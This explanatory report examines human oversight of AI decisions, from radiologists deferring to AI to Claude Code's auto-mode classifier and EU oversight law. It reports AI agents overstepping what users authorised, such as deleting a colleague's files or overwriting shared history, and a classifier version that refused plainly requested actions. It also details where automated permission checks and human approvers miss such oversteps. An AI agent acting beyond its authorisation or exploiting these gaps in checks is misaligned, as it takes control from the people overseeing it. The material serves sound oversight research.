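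Suppose an algorithm forecasts sales of 100 for each of two products, and a shop manager expects 140 for both. She knows about a local festival that will raise sales of the first product, and 140 is right. She has no extra information about the second and has misread the sales data, so 100 is right. If she averages the two forecasts, she orders 120 of each and is wrong by 20 both times. She should have used her own forecast for the first product and the algorithm's for the second.

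In a second experiment, telling participants which data the algorithm used reduced their error by 25%, even though they still couldn't see how it worked. In a third, Balakrishnan and colleagues encouraged people to stop averaging and to depart from the algorithm only because of their private information, and error fell by 34%. Most organisations could afford to try both remedies.

Professionals have similar trouble. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 radiologists assessed chest X-rays from 324 past patients. They always saw the X-ray and, depending on the experimental condition, also saw an AI system's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The system had been trained only on X-rays, so the history gave radiologists information the system lacked.

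The researchers used three designs because each has a weakness. In the first, radiologists assessed a different set of 15 patients under each condition, which avoids repetition but doesn't show how advice changes a radiologist's view of the same patient. In the second, they assessed the same 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget the earlier ones. In the third, they assessed 50 patients without the AI's probabilities and then again with them. This design didn't depend on forgetting, but a second look might have helped by itself.

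The AI system was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its probabilities did not improve their accuracy on average or save them much time. The probabilities helped when the system was confident and did harm when it was uncertain. Clinical history did improve accuracy. Accuracy here means agreement with the average view of five experienced chest specialists, because most of these conditions have no definitive test. The specialists also saw the history, so radiologists who had it may have scored higher partly because they drew the usual conclusions from it.

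To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how radiologists update:

$$\text{log odds after advice}=b\times(\text{evidence from the AI})+d\times(\text{log odds before advice}).$$

An ideal reader has $b=d=1$ and counts only the AI evidence that her own information doesn't already contain. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight relative to their own view, and treated its evidence as independent even though both came from the same X-ray. The researchers show that too little weight alone would only reduce the benefit of advice, whereas ignoring the overlap can make advice harmful.

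Their estimates imply that a hospital should give most cases either to a radiologist without AI or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with AI. That is nearly the opposite of common practice, in which the radiologist sees the AI's output and has the final say. If training could correct the mistakes, many more cases should go to radiologists with AI.

### Judging before or after seeing the advice

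Asking reviewers to commit to an answer before they see the system's seems like an obvious safeguard. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported in 2021 that techniques that force people to think for themselves can reduce overreliance on AI.

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, November 2026) reports a randomised experiment in which 48 physicians, 18 of them final-year medical students, classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half saw the AI's answer before giving their own. The other half answered first, then saw the AI's answer and could revise theirs. The researchers told everyone that the system had been 96% accurate in validation, but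 set it to be right in 90% of the first ten cases, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten.

The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The AI was always wrong in the last block and there were only two possible answers, so the physicians must have given its wrong answer 42% of the time. Only six of the 48 mentioned afterwards that the system had become less reliable, and only 18 said so when the researchers asked about changes. Judging first did not improve accuracy overall, and in the last block those who judged first were less accurate (52% against 65%).

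In the judge-first group, physicians' first answers did not get significantly worse as the system failed. From the second block onwards, however, their accuracy with the AI was lower than that of their first answers, so many of them had replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. Their confidence in their first answers also fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the physicians wrongly doubted themselves rather than the AI.

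This may explain the conflict with the earlier findings. Judging first helps people who would otherwise accept the advice without looking at the case, but it helps less when they have looked, disagree, and defer anyway because they believe the system is right 96% of the time. One experiment can't settle the question, though. The physicians had no patient to examine, and the system failed faster and more completely than most real ones would. In the last block, the researchers also mismatched the sound and the picture on the screen, so it is unclear how much of the final result came from the AI's errors alone.

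Recording the first answer is still worthwhile if the organisation uses it. Suppose doctors' first answers are right 75% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated to the system's. They will agree with the system in 70% of cases if it is right 90% of the time, but in only 55% if it is right 60% of the time. A single doctor is unlikely to notice this difference over ten cases, but a hospital that pools thousands of first answers would. Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers may be better placed than busy physicians to detect a malfunction. They add that judging first may help preserve diagnostic skill, although it takes longer.

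### What evidence to show

A reviewer can't correct an error that she can't detect from the evidence she has. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies. In the first, 12 employees of a large technology company supervised an AI agent that used websites for them. One participant read in the agent's log that it had put three items in an online shopping cart and believed it, although the browser showed only two. When the agent had to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer despite the supervision.

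With another 12 people, the researchers then tested three ways of summarising the agent's work. People found the most errors with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and the fewest with a flowchart of the agent's steps. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent had followed a reasonable process, and a flowchart makes the process look reasonable even when the agent carried out one step badly.

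In the third study, also of 12 people, a new interface built around requirements and assumptions helped participants find errors faster, by 0.65 standard deviations. Their accuracy hardly changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. The samples are too small for precise estimates, but the studies give designers good reason to test whether reviewers find more errors, instead of relying on how much reviewers like an interface or how confident they feel.

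Another option is to show the reviewer no recommendation. In *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, Guo and Spiess (2026) propose that an algorithm pick out a few facts about each case and leave the conclusion to the person. For a patient with a stomach bleed, it might highlight a low pulse and an unusual drop in haemoglobin. This should make double counting easier to avoid, because the doctor can recognise facts she has already considered, whereas an estimated risk of 10% doesn't show which facts went into it. She can also check the highlighted facts against the patient's record.

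Guo and Spiess tested an algorithm that chooses which facts to show a reader, using data about 1,500 homes near Minneapolis. Choosing up to ten facts to suit each home cut the simulated reader's loss by more than half compared with showing the same facts for every home. Ten well-chosen facts even worked better than all 43, because a reader who takes each fact at face value can draw the wrong conclusion from some of them. The readers were mathematical models, so a hospital would need to test the method with doctors. It would also need to let doctors open the full record, since the algorithm may leave out the fact that matters.

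### Deciding, or reporting to the system

A reviewer can inform the final decision without making it, by reporting what she knows and letting the system combine it with other information. Ibrahim, Kim and Tong (2021), in *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, point out that people's forecasts can improve an algorithm's forecasts even when the people are less accurate than the algorithm.

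An organisation could ask the shop manager for her sales forecast, or for how much it should adjust for things only she knows. Her forecast of 140 mixes her knowledge of the festival with her misreading of the sales data. If asked for an adjustment, she would answer +40 for the festival product and zero for the other. Ibrahim and colleagues prove that asking for the adjustment gives more accurate predictions when people make random errors, and experiments with students and online workers supported this. The advantage is larger when people make bigger errors in handling data the algorithm already has, and smaller when they are erratic about their private information. Someone who was perfectly consistent would do equally well with either question.

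In the hospital, the doctor could record that the patient takes blood thinners, and the system would raise its estimate of his risk from 10% to 25% and apply the hospital's threshold. This avoids double counting, because the system's designers know which facts it has already used. It also keeps the doctor's fear of lawsuits out of the calculation, unless that fear affects what she reports. A doctor who wants a patient admitted could exaggerate, and Agarwal and colleagues leave such strategic reporting for future research.

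The system also has to give each report the right weight. It can learn the weight for a report of blood thinners from past cases, but not for something a doctor sees once in her career. A reasonable design has doctors report common facts in fixed fields and lets them override the result for anything the fields don't cover. A patient's refusal should have its own field that blocks admission directly.

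### Recording reasons

A reviewer's note such as "clinical judgment" or "seems high risk" gives the organisation almost no information. On a more useful form, the reviewer records what she knows that the system may not, how she found out, and whether she is applying a different priority or a limit. "Takes blood thinners, patient told me, not in his record" identifies a missing input. "Lives alone, nobody to call an ambulance" might be evidence about the patient's chances of a bleed or a reason to worry more about missing one, and a follow-up question can establish which she meant.

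If reviewers have to fill in a form giving their reasons only when they override the system, agreeing becomes the quickest way to finish. The organisation can reduce this pressure by also asking for reasons in a random sample of agreements. The answers can also help identify reviews that didn't contribute, since a reviewer who can't name anything she checked probably added nothing to the decision. The form should accept "No particular reason" as an answer, or people will invent reasons.

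### Workload and the loss of skill

Sending a reviewer more cases can lead her to catch fewer errors. Suppose a careful review takes four minutes and she has six hours a day, enough for 90 cases. One case in 20 contains an error, and at this pace she catches 80% of them, or 3.6 a day. If the organisation sends her 300 cases, she has 72 seconds for each. If her catch rate falls to 20%, she finds only three errors a day, although she now reviews every case. A system that could choose 90 cases containing ten of the errors would let her catch eight. (The catch rates are invented. An organisation can measure its own by varying the workload.)

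Over time, reviewers may also lose the ability to do the work they are checking. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the design of AI agents makes this likely. Agents produce plans, explanations and actions faster than anyone can read them, and repeatedly ask for approval. Users look for evidence and solve problems themselves less often, so they become worse at judging what the agent did. Their careless approvals may then become training data for later agents. This argument updates the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 point that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails, which she called the irony of automation.

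Mitchell and colleagues' position paper reports no new experiment. It relies on research into other kinds of automation, studies of chatbot users and developers' accounts of their own work. This evidence makes the argument plausible, but it doesn't show how much skill people lose by supervising agents, or how quickly. Some of the most direct evidence of lost skill comes from medicine. TIME describes a study of European doctors who used AI to help find polyps, growths that can become cancerous. When they later worked without AI, they found fewer pre-cancerous polyps than they had before they started using it. The study was observational and the cause is unclear. Patients may not have been worse off overall, since the doctors found more polyps while using the AI.

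Loss of skill matters more for some kinds of information than for others. A doctor needs practice to notice a faint heart murmur, but not to hear a patient say that he refuses to stay. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers, training them to recognise fatigue and giving them work that maintains their expertise. An organisation can have each reviewer handle some cases without the system every month, which helps maintain her skill, and compare her results with her earlier ones to measure any loss.

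### Checking that a review still carries information

An organisation can test reviewers by planting cases whose answers it already knows. Dratsch and colleagues used this method in an experiment that the European data protection supervisor cites as evidence of automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, explains that they showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

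| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Planted cases show this kind of dependence clearly, but the figures don't carry over directly to ordinary work. Reviewers have far more reason to suspect a system that is wrong in 30% of cases than one that is wrong in 1%, so they may do even worse when errors are rare. Reviewers who recognise a planted case will also take unusual care over it. Small samples give imprecise estimates, so someone who catches 16 of 20 planted errors could plausibly have a true rate anywhere between 56% and 94%. A case built from old records has no patient to talk to, so it can't test whether the doctor would have asked about blood thinners. To test that, a hospital could use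 actors or check a sample of real conversations.

Override rates are easier to collect than error rates but hard to interpret without them. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) tracked 389 radiologists and 117,063 scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The radiologists agreed with the AI in 97% of cases where it found no clot and 84% where it found one. In the first year they rejected 30% of the clots it reported, and the rate later fell. It may have fallen because the radiologists learned when to trust the system or because they stopped checking it.

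An override rate that equals the system's error rate doesn't show that the reviewer is catching the errors. If 160 of 1,000 reported clots are false alarms, a radiologist who rejects 160 reports at random removes only about 26 false alarms and dismisses about 134 real clots. As with approval rates, the organisation needs to know which reports she rejected, and what later tests found. Some results may be missing, because doctors may order fewer tests for patients whose clots they have dismissed.

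If reviewers record an answer before seeing the advice, the organisation can also count how often advice changes a right answer to a wrong one. *Large language model assistance for report-based carotid plaque AHA classification*, a study of doctors grading deposits in neck arteries, compared readings with and without AI. Junior doctors were right without AI and wrong with it in 33 of 800 readings, or 4.1%, but their most common mistake fell from 88 cases to 21 with AI. The organisation therefore needs to count the answers that advice corrects as well as those it makes wrong, because the second count alone would make the AI look harmful. It can also compare first and final answers using Guo, Wu and colleagues' measure of information value.

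Another check is to give the same case to two reviewers who can't see each other's answers. High agreement is weak evidence of care when almost every answer is the same. Two people who each approve 97% of requests at random will agree 94% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ expected by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

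Kappa is zero for the two random approvers, but it will be high for two reviewers who both copy the system, so at least one reviewer should work without seeing the system's output. Disagreement can also be misleading. If only one of two doctors has spoken to the patient, they may disagree because that doctor has the kind of information the review is meant to collect.

Time per case is the easiest check to automate, but also the easiest to misread. A reviewer who approves a ten-page report in five seconds has not read it, but in less extreme cases a short review may come from an expert and a long one from someone who is confused or distracted. In the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants became faster with the new interface but not noticeably more accurate. Whether a reviewer slows down for difficult cases is more informative. Someone who spends 20 seconds on every case,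 including those with planted errors, is probably not examining any of them. Requiring a minimum time would not help much, because the reviewer could leave the case open and wait.

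## Replacing a person's approval with an automated check

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, used to stop for the user's approval before most actions that edited files, ran commands or reached the network. Since August 14, 2026, new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans have started in "auto mode". In this mode, a second AI model, which Anthropic calls the classifier, reviews the riskier actions and blocks those that look dangerous or go beyond what the user has permitted. Most other actions run without a prompt. A user who watches the session is therefore on the loop rather than in it, while one who leaves it running overnight is out of the loop for most of what the agent does.

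### Approving commands and rejecting plans

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the agent's plans. A plan describes the agent's intended work before it edits anything, and the user can accept the plan or send it back with changes. A permission prompt usually shows a single command, such as one to install a package or delete a folder.

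The gap suggests that people express their priorities mostly when they review the plan. A user who wants a quick repair instead of a rewrite can say so when she reads it. By the time the agent asks to run the third of forty commands, it has settled on an approach, and she has little to disagree with in the command itself. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) is consistent with this. A model classified the decisions in about 400,000 sessions, and on average users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it.

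Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers why they stepped in while an agent was working. 65% said the agent had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, 54% said it had chosen a bad or overcomplicated approach, and 51% said it had changed more than they asked. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. Some plans are rejected because of a case fact rather than a difference in priorities. For example, a user may reject a plan because it relies on a server that her company has shut down. The 39% includes both kinds of rejection.

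The 97% approval rate is much weaker evidence of how carefully people review commands, because it doesn't show which requests they refused. Anthropic says most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, so even a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them.

Users' settings are better evidence that many had stopped reviewing. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts switched off, and 62% of users had at some point bypassed them or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands. In Wu and colleagues' survey, even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the others.

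Sometimes an approval prompt doesn't give even an attentive user enough information to judge the action. A request to run a setup script, for example, looks routine whatever the script contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed the command but not what it would do to the files.

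*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver, so a record of approvals is a poor guide to what users want. If a company trained a check to imitate those approvals, the check could treat everything users clicked through as something they wanted. Rejected plans and corrections would probably be better training data, because people have to think of an objection before they reject or correct something.

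### What the paid testers missed

To compare the classifier with human reviewers, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. (Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.) The testers stopped the command 13.6% of the time, and the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The published totals imply this breakdown:

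| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. On this task, the testers' decisions added almost no information to the classifier's.

The testers also did worse as the session went on. They stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. This looks like approval fatigue, the decline in attention to approval requests as they accumulate. But the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start, which could explain some of the drop. The classifier's rate did not change with the length of the session.

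These results measure how well people recognise danger but not how well they know their own aims, because the testers worked in an environment set up for the study and not on their own projects. None of them had a database that only they knew was irreplaceable, or a colleague whose files they had promised to leave alone. Developers protecting their own work might read each prompt more carefully, though perhaps not under a deadline.

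People did much better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). Participants with no professional software background supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and shopping. Those who had to approve every action blocked 60% of the ones that went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages. There were only 18 prompts, and each described the action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved. The two studies differ in too many other ways to attribute the better result to the wording alone, but people can evidently notice an agent overstepping when a prompt makes clear what the agent is about to do.

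Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded the harm in each and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

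### What people still tell the check

The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's written instructions and the agent's proposed actions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations or, in most cases, the output of earlier commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from March 2026, says that the explanations could lead the classifier to a bad decision, and that the output could include instructions an attacker planted in outside content.

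Users and organisations can supply several other kinds of information, which Anthropic's documentation describes:

| What people supply | Example | What it tells the check |
|---|---|---|
| Messages during the task | "Don't push until I've reviewed this" | The aim, and what the user permits or forbids |
| A list of trusted systems | The company's own code repositories and storage | Mostly facts about what is inside the organisation |
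| Unconditional block rules | Never send confidential code outside the company | Limits that no request can lift |
| Conditional block rules | No overwriting of a project's shared history | Limits that a specific request can lift |
| Exceptions | A routine clean-up that the default rules block | Standing permission |
| "Ask" rules | Check with a person before publishing code | Decisions reserved for a person |

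If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Repeated blocks often mean that the classifier is missing information about the organisation's systems. By default it trusts only the folder the agent is working in and the repositories linked to that folder, so it may treat a company's own storage as an outside destination until someone lists it as trusted.

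According to Anthropic's documentation on permission modes, a boundary such as "don't push" holds until the user lifts it, and the agent cannot decide for itself that a condition has been met. But the boundary exists only in the conversation and can disappear when the software condenses a long session, so a limit that must always hold belongs in a written rule.

People seem reluctant to write firm rules in advance. In another condition of Yan's experiment, 35 participants set a rule for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. The options were "allow", "ask" and "never", and participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. They blocked only 40% of the overstepping actions, fewer than the people who approved everything one by one. Yan assigned some participants to this condition after random assignment had ended, so this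 comparison is less reliable than a fully randomised one. Of the 148 overstepping actions that went ahead, 133 had a person's approval. Choosing "ask" only postpones the decision, and the person who eventually makes it may be no more careful than before.

### Consent as information

Whether an action is acceptable can depend entirely on what somebody has agreed to. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a customer-service agent that issues a refund. The refund is legitimate until someone withdraws the agent's authority to issue it. The amount, recipient and command are the same either way, so examining the command cannot show whether the agent still has that authority.

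One study tested automated reviewers on 50 operations, each in two situations where the evidence permitted the operation and two where it did not. A model built to detect unsafe content let through all 80 permitted requests in the test set, but also 72 of the 80 forbidden ones. Two other systems, which judged requests against a stated authorisation policy, got all 160 right. An automated check can therefore follow a person's consent when it is given the evidence, but this is a different skill from recognising harmful content.

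Anthropic's engineers tested a version of the classifier that saw the agent's actions but not the user's messages. It missed the fewest dangerous actions of any version they tried, but it refused things that users had plainly asked for, because it couldn't tell which actions they had permitted.

Under its instructions, the classifier checks whether the user has given permission rather than guessing what she would agree to. It treats anything the agent chooses on its own initiative as unauthorised until she says otherwise. For example, a request to "clean up my branches" does not authorise deleting a whole batch of them.

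The rule is hard to apply. In March 2026, Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped. The actions came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so this test reflects users' own aims more closely than the study of paid testers does. The classifier missed about nine of the 52 (17%). With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

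In most of the misses the engineers examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) as permission to overwrite the project's shared history, or treat one earlier approval as permission for every similar action. The engineers tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

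The 17% miss rate also depends on how heavily missed oversteps are weighed against needless blocks. A fast first stage flags anything suspicious, and a slower second stage reconsiders what the first has flagged. The first stage alone missed 6.6% of the overstepping actions and would have blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees. Adding the second stage cut needless blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%.

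If one action in 1,000 oversteps, then over 100,000 actions the second stage prevents about 8,100 needless blocks and lets through about ten extra overstepping actions. This is a good trade unless letting one through is more than about 780 times as bad as a needless block. A needless block does little harm, because the agent usually finds another way to proceed. Someone trying out an idea in an empty folder would probably accept the trade, but someone working on a hospital's live database might not. Anthropic set this balance for everyone, although an organisation can add stricter rules for its own systems.

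### Limits that nobody has stated

An independent test in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gave much worse results than the study of paid testers. It ran Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Qwen Code on 128 maintenance tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. Many of the requests were deliberately vague about which objects the agent could act on. Claude Code's check approved 13 of the 24 actions that went beyond what the user had authorized, Codex's approved 78 of 84, and Qwen Code's approved 28 of 35.

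Most of these actions did not look dangerous. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old files from several projects but didn't say that it could delete only her own. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files, and the check allowed it. Of the 143 actions that went too far, 132 broke rules that appeared in neither the user's request nor the output of earlier commands. A person who knew those rules could have stopped the actions, but the check had no access to the rules.

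Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request saying which owner, environment and part of the software the agent could affect, and had the checks judge the same actions again. This improved both kinds of error:

| Check | Overstepping actions approved, original request | With the added sentence | Permitted actions blocked, original request | With the added sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
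| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Claude Code's rate for the original requests is higher here than in the first run because its check doesn't always give the same answer. On three occasions it approved 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions.

When the agents repeated the tasks with the added sentences, they proposed no overstepping actions in 384 runs. The sentences came from the benchmark's answer key, and users' own instructions may be less complete.

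Giving the check more facts did not make up for a missing limit. In tests with a range of models, showing the check the output of earlier commands did not reduce misses overall under the original requests. Once the limits were explicit, the same output cut misses from 9% to 2%. Information that a file belongs to a colleague helps only if the check is also given the rule that colleagues' files are off limits. A stronger model did not reliably help either.

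Codex's remaining errors show another weakness in its check, which rates how well the user has authorised an action and, separately, how risky the action is. In one run with the added sentence, it rated 30 actions as poorly authorised but only moderately risky, and it approved 16 of them, usually citing that the action was reversible or small in scale. The check allowed a low enough risk to outweigh a limit on what the user had authorised.

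### From approving to interrupting

Some users were already letting Claude Code run without approving each action before auto mode existed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5% for new users.

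Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking every step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more correction. New users have less reason to interrupt because they can refuse an action at the prompt. Wu and colleagues found no sign that developers who gave agents more autonomy compensated with closer review or more safeguards. Interruption works better against a mistaken approach, which takes time to unfold, than against a command that deletes a folder in a second.

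People most often interrupted the agent to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Only 5% of interruptions were to change the requirements. The agent's own pauses seem to have brought in more of the user's priorities, since the agent offered a choice between approaches in 35% of them and asked about a vague request in another 13%. It sought approval for an action in only 11%.

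According to the documentation, auto mode nudges the agent to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, unless the user's instructions call for them. Anthropic has written elsewhere that some gaps in a plan depend on preferences or intent, which only the user can settle. A team that turns off permission prompts because nobody reads them could therefore also lose questions that people do answer with care. The team can reduce this risk by reviewing plans before work starts and telling the agent which choices to ask about.

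### What to delegate

An organisation can reasonably leave the search for dangerous commands to a check like this, because most users give such commands little attention and the classifier is not subject to fatigue. The test with the added sentences suggests that the organisation can also leave the check to apply written limits. It cannot expect the check to supply a limit that nobody has stated, decide how much risk a project should bear, or consent on the user's behalf.

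Adding another automated reviewer does not solve this. When Jing and colleagues put a second model after one that was already 99% accurate on a set of access requests, the second model removed the only wrong approval but also refused 171 legitimate requests. It had no more information than the first about what people had permitted.

An organisation loses more by delegating approval if its people were reviewing carefully before. Anthropic's engineers wrote in March that for someone who carefully checks every action, the classifier is arguably worse than their own review. The August announcement still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. An "ask" rule can reserve these changes for a person, who is more likely to read each one if there are few. The prompt should name what the action will change and whose work it affects, because the reviewer may know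 something about either that the check doesn't have.

Users will also keep supplying limits after the check has run. When someone undoes an action that the check allowed, or approves one that it blocked, the organisation should ask why. If the person says that the files belonged to another team, the organisation can turn that limit into a rule before the next session.

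## What the law requires of the person in the loop

Developers can mostly decide for themselves whether to approve an agent's commands. A lender that uses software to reject applicants has less choice, because EU and UK law give a person a role in some decisions about other people.

Suppose a man applies for a loan, and the lender's AI system estimates a 14% risk that he won't repay it. The lender loses nine times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, so it refuses anyone whose risk is above 10%. The system has treated last year's fall in his income as permanent, although he was on parental leave and is now back on full pay. With this information, its estimate would be about 6%. An employee reviews the refusal.

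| Rules | What she must know | What she must be able to do | What this protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | The system's abilities and weaknesses, how to read its output, and the danger of relying on it too much | Disregard, override or reverse an output, or stop the system | Mainly limits, such as people's basic rights. Case facts only if she has another way to get them |
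| EU GDPR, Article 22 | The relevant data, including what the applicant tells her | Change the decision | Case facts from the applicant, and limits such as his consent |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Enough to take a real part in the decision | Influence the decision, or reconsider it if he asks | Case facts from the applicant, and fewer limits |

None of these rules gives the employee authority over the outcome weights. The lender can keep its 10% threshold even if she thinks it is too cautious.

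### The EU AI Act

The AI Act classes credit scoring as high-risk because, according to *Recital 58*, it determines people's access to money and essential services. A credit-scoring system that profiles people is always high-risk under the Act, even when an employee is involved.

The European Commission's *Article 14* page, which carries the law as it stood on July 27, 2026, lists what a high-risk system must enable its overseers to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

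- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

None of these abilities involves knowing anything about the applicant. The system's provider, usually its developer, could give the employee all five, and she might still not find out about the parental leave. But knowing the system's weaknesses could lead her to discover it. If she reads in the instructions that the system treats any fall in income as permanent, she has a reason to phone the applicant and ask.

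Article 14 doesn't restrict an employee's reasons for overriding the system, but the stated aim of oversight is to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. An employee serves that aim when she stops the system from penalising parental leave, since the penalty may be unlawful discrimination. Article 14 doesn't give her a say in how much risk the lender should take.

The article also doesn't require anyone to approve each decision. A lender could send refusals automatically while an employee monitors them, which would put her on the loop. The exception is for systems that identify people at a distance, for example from camera footage, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

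The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the duties of the deployer, here the lender. The lender must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell applicants that it uses the system to make or help make decisions about them. If the lender has reason to think the system endangers people's rights, it must stop using the system and inform the provider and the authorities.

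*Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the law for giving providers the duty to make overseers aware of automation bias. It argues that this duty leaves out causes in the design and setting of the work, and that a court would find awareness hard to enforce. The criticism seems right. If the lender allows 90 seconds for each application, a warning from the provider won't give the employee time to phone anyone. A regulator could argue that "necessary support" includes enough time, but the Act sets no minimum.

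These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start date from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for credit scoring and the other uses listed in the Act's Annex III. For AI in products covered by EU safety laws, the date is August 2, 2028. The EU delayed the duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

If a provider lawfully sells one unit of a credit-scoring system before the start date, it can keep selling units of the same type and model without meeting Article 14 until it significantly changes the design. A lender could therefore install an exempt system in 2028.

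The same regulation weakened a separate duty to make staff competent with AI. Organisations must now support their staff's learning but don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Article 26 still requires competent overseers, so a lender can't meet that requirement merely by offering everyone a course.

### Article 22 of the GDPR and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The preamble cites the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

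A lender can still automate the decision if it is necessary for a contract with the applicant, if a law authorises it, or if the applicant explicitly consents. When the lender relies on the contract or on consent, the applicant has the right to have a person intervene, to give his point of view and to contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health data.

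Alternatively, the lender can have an employee make the decision, and Article 22 then doesn't apply. Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, the employee's involvement must be more than a token gesture. She needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and she should consider all the relevant data.

The loan could go three ways:

- **The employee decides.** She reads the whole file, phones the applicant and approves the loan. Article 22 does not apply, because the decision was not solely automated.
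- **The employee only signs.** She confirms every refusal without opening the file. The decision is solely automated, and it is unlawful unless one of the exceptions covers it.
- **The system decides and the applicant objects.** Under the contract or consent exception, an employee must hear him. He mentions his parental leave, and she can correct the estimate.

In the last case, the law gives the applicant a way to supply a fact about his case that only he knows. His consent is a limit, because without it or another exception the lender may not automate the decision, however accurate the system is.

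Many lenders don't calculate the score themselves. In the SCHUFA case, which the EU's Court of Justice decided in December 2023, a lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied her score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that its customers made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused consumer loans to applicants with poor scores.

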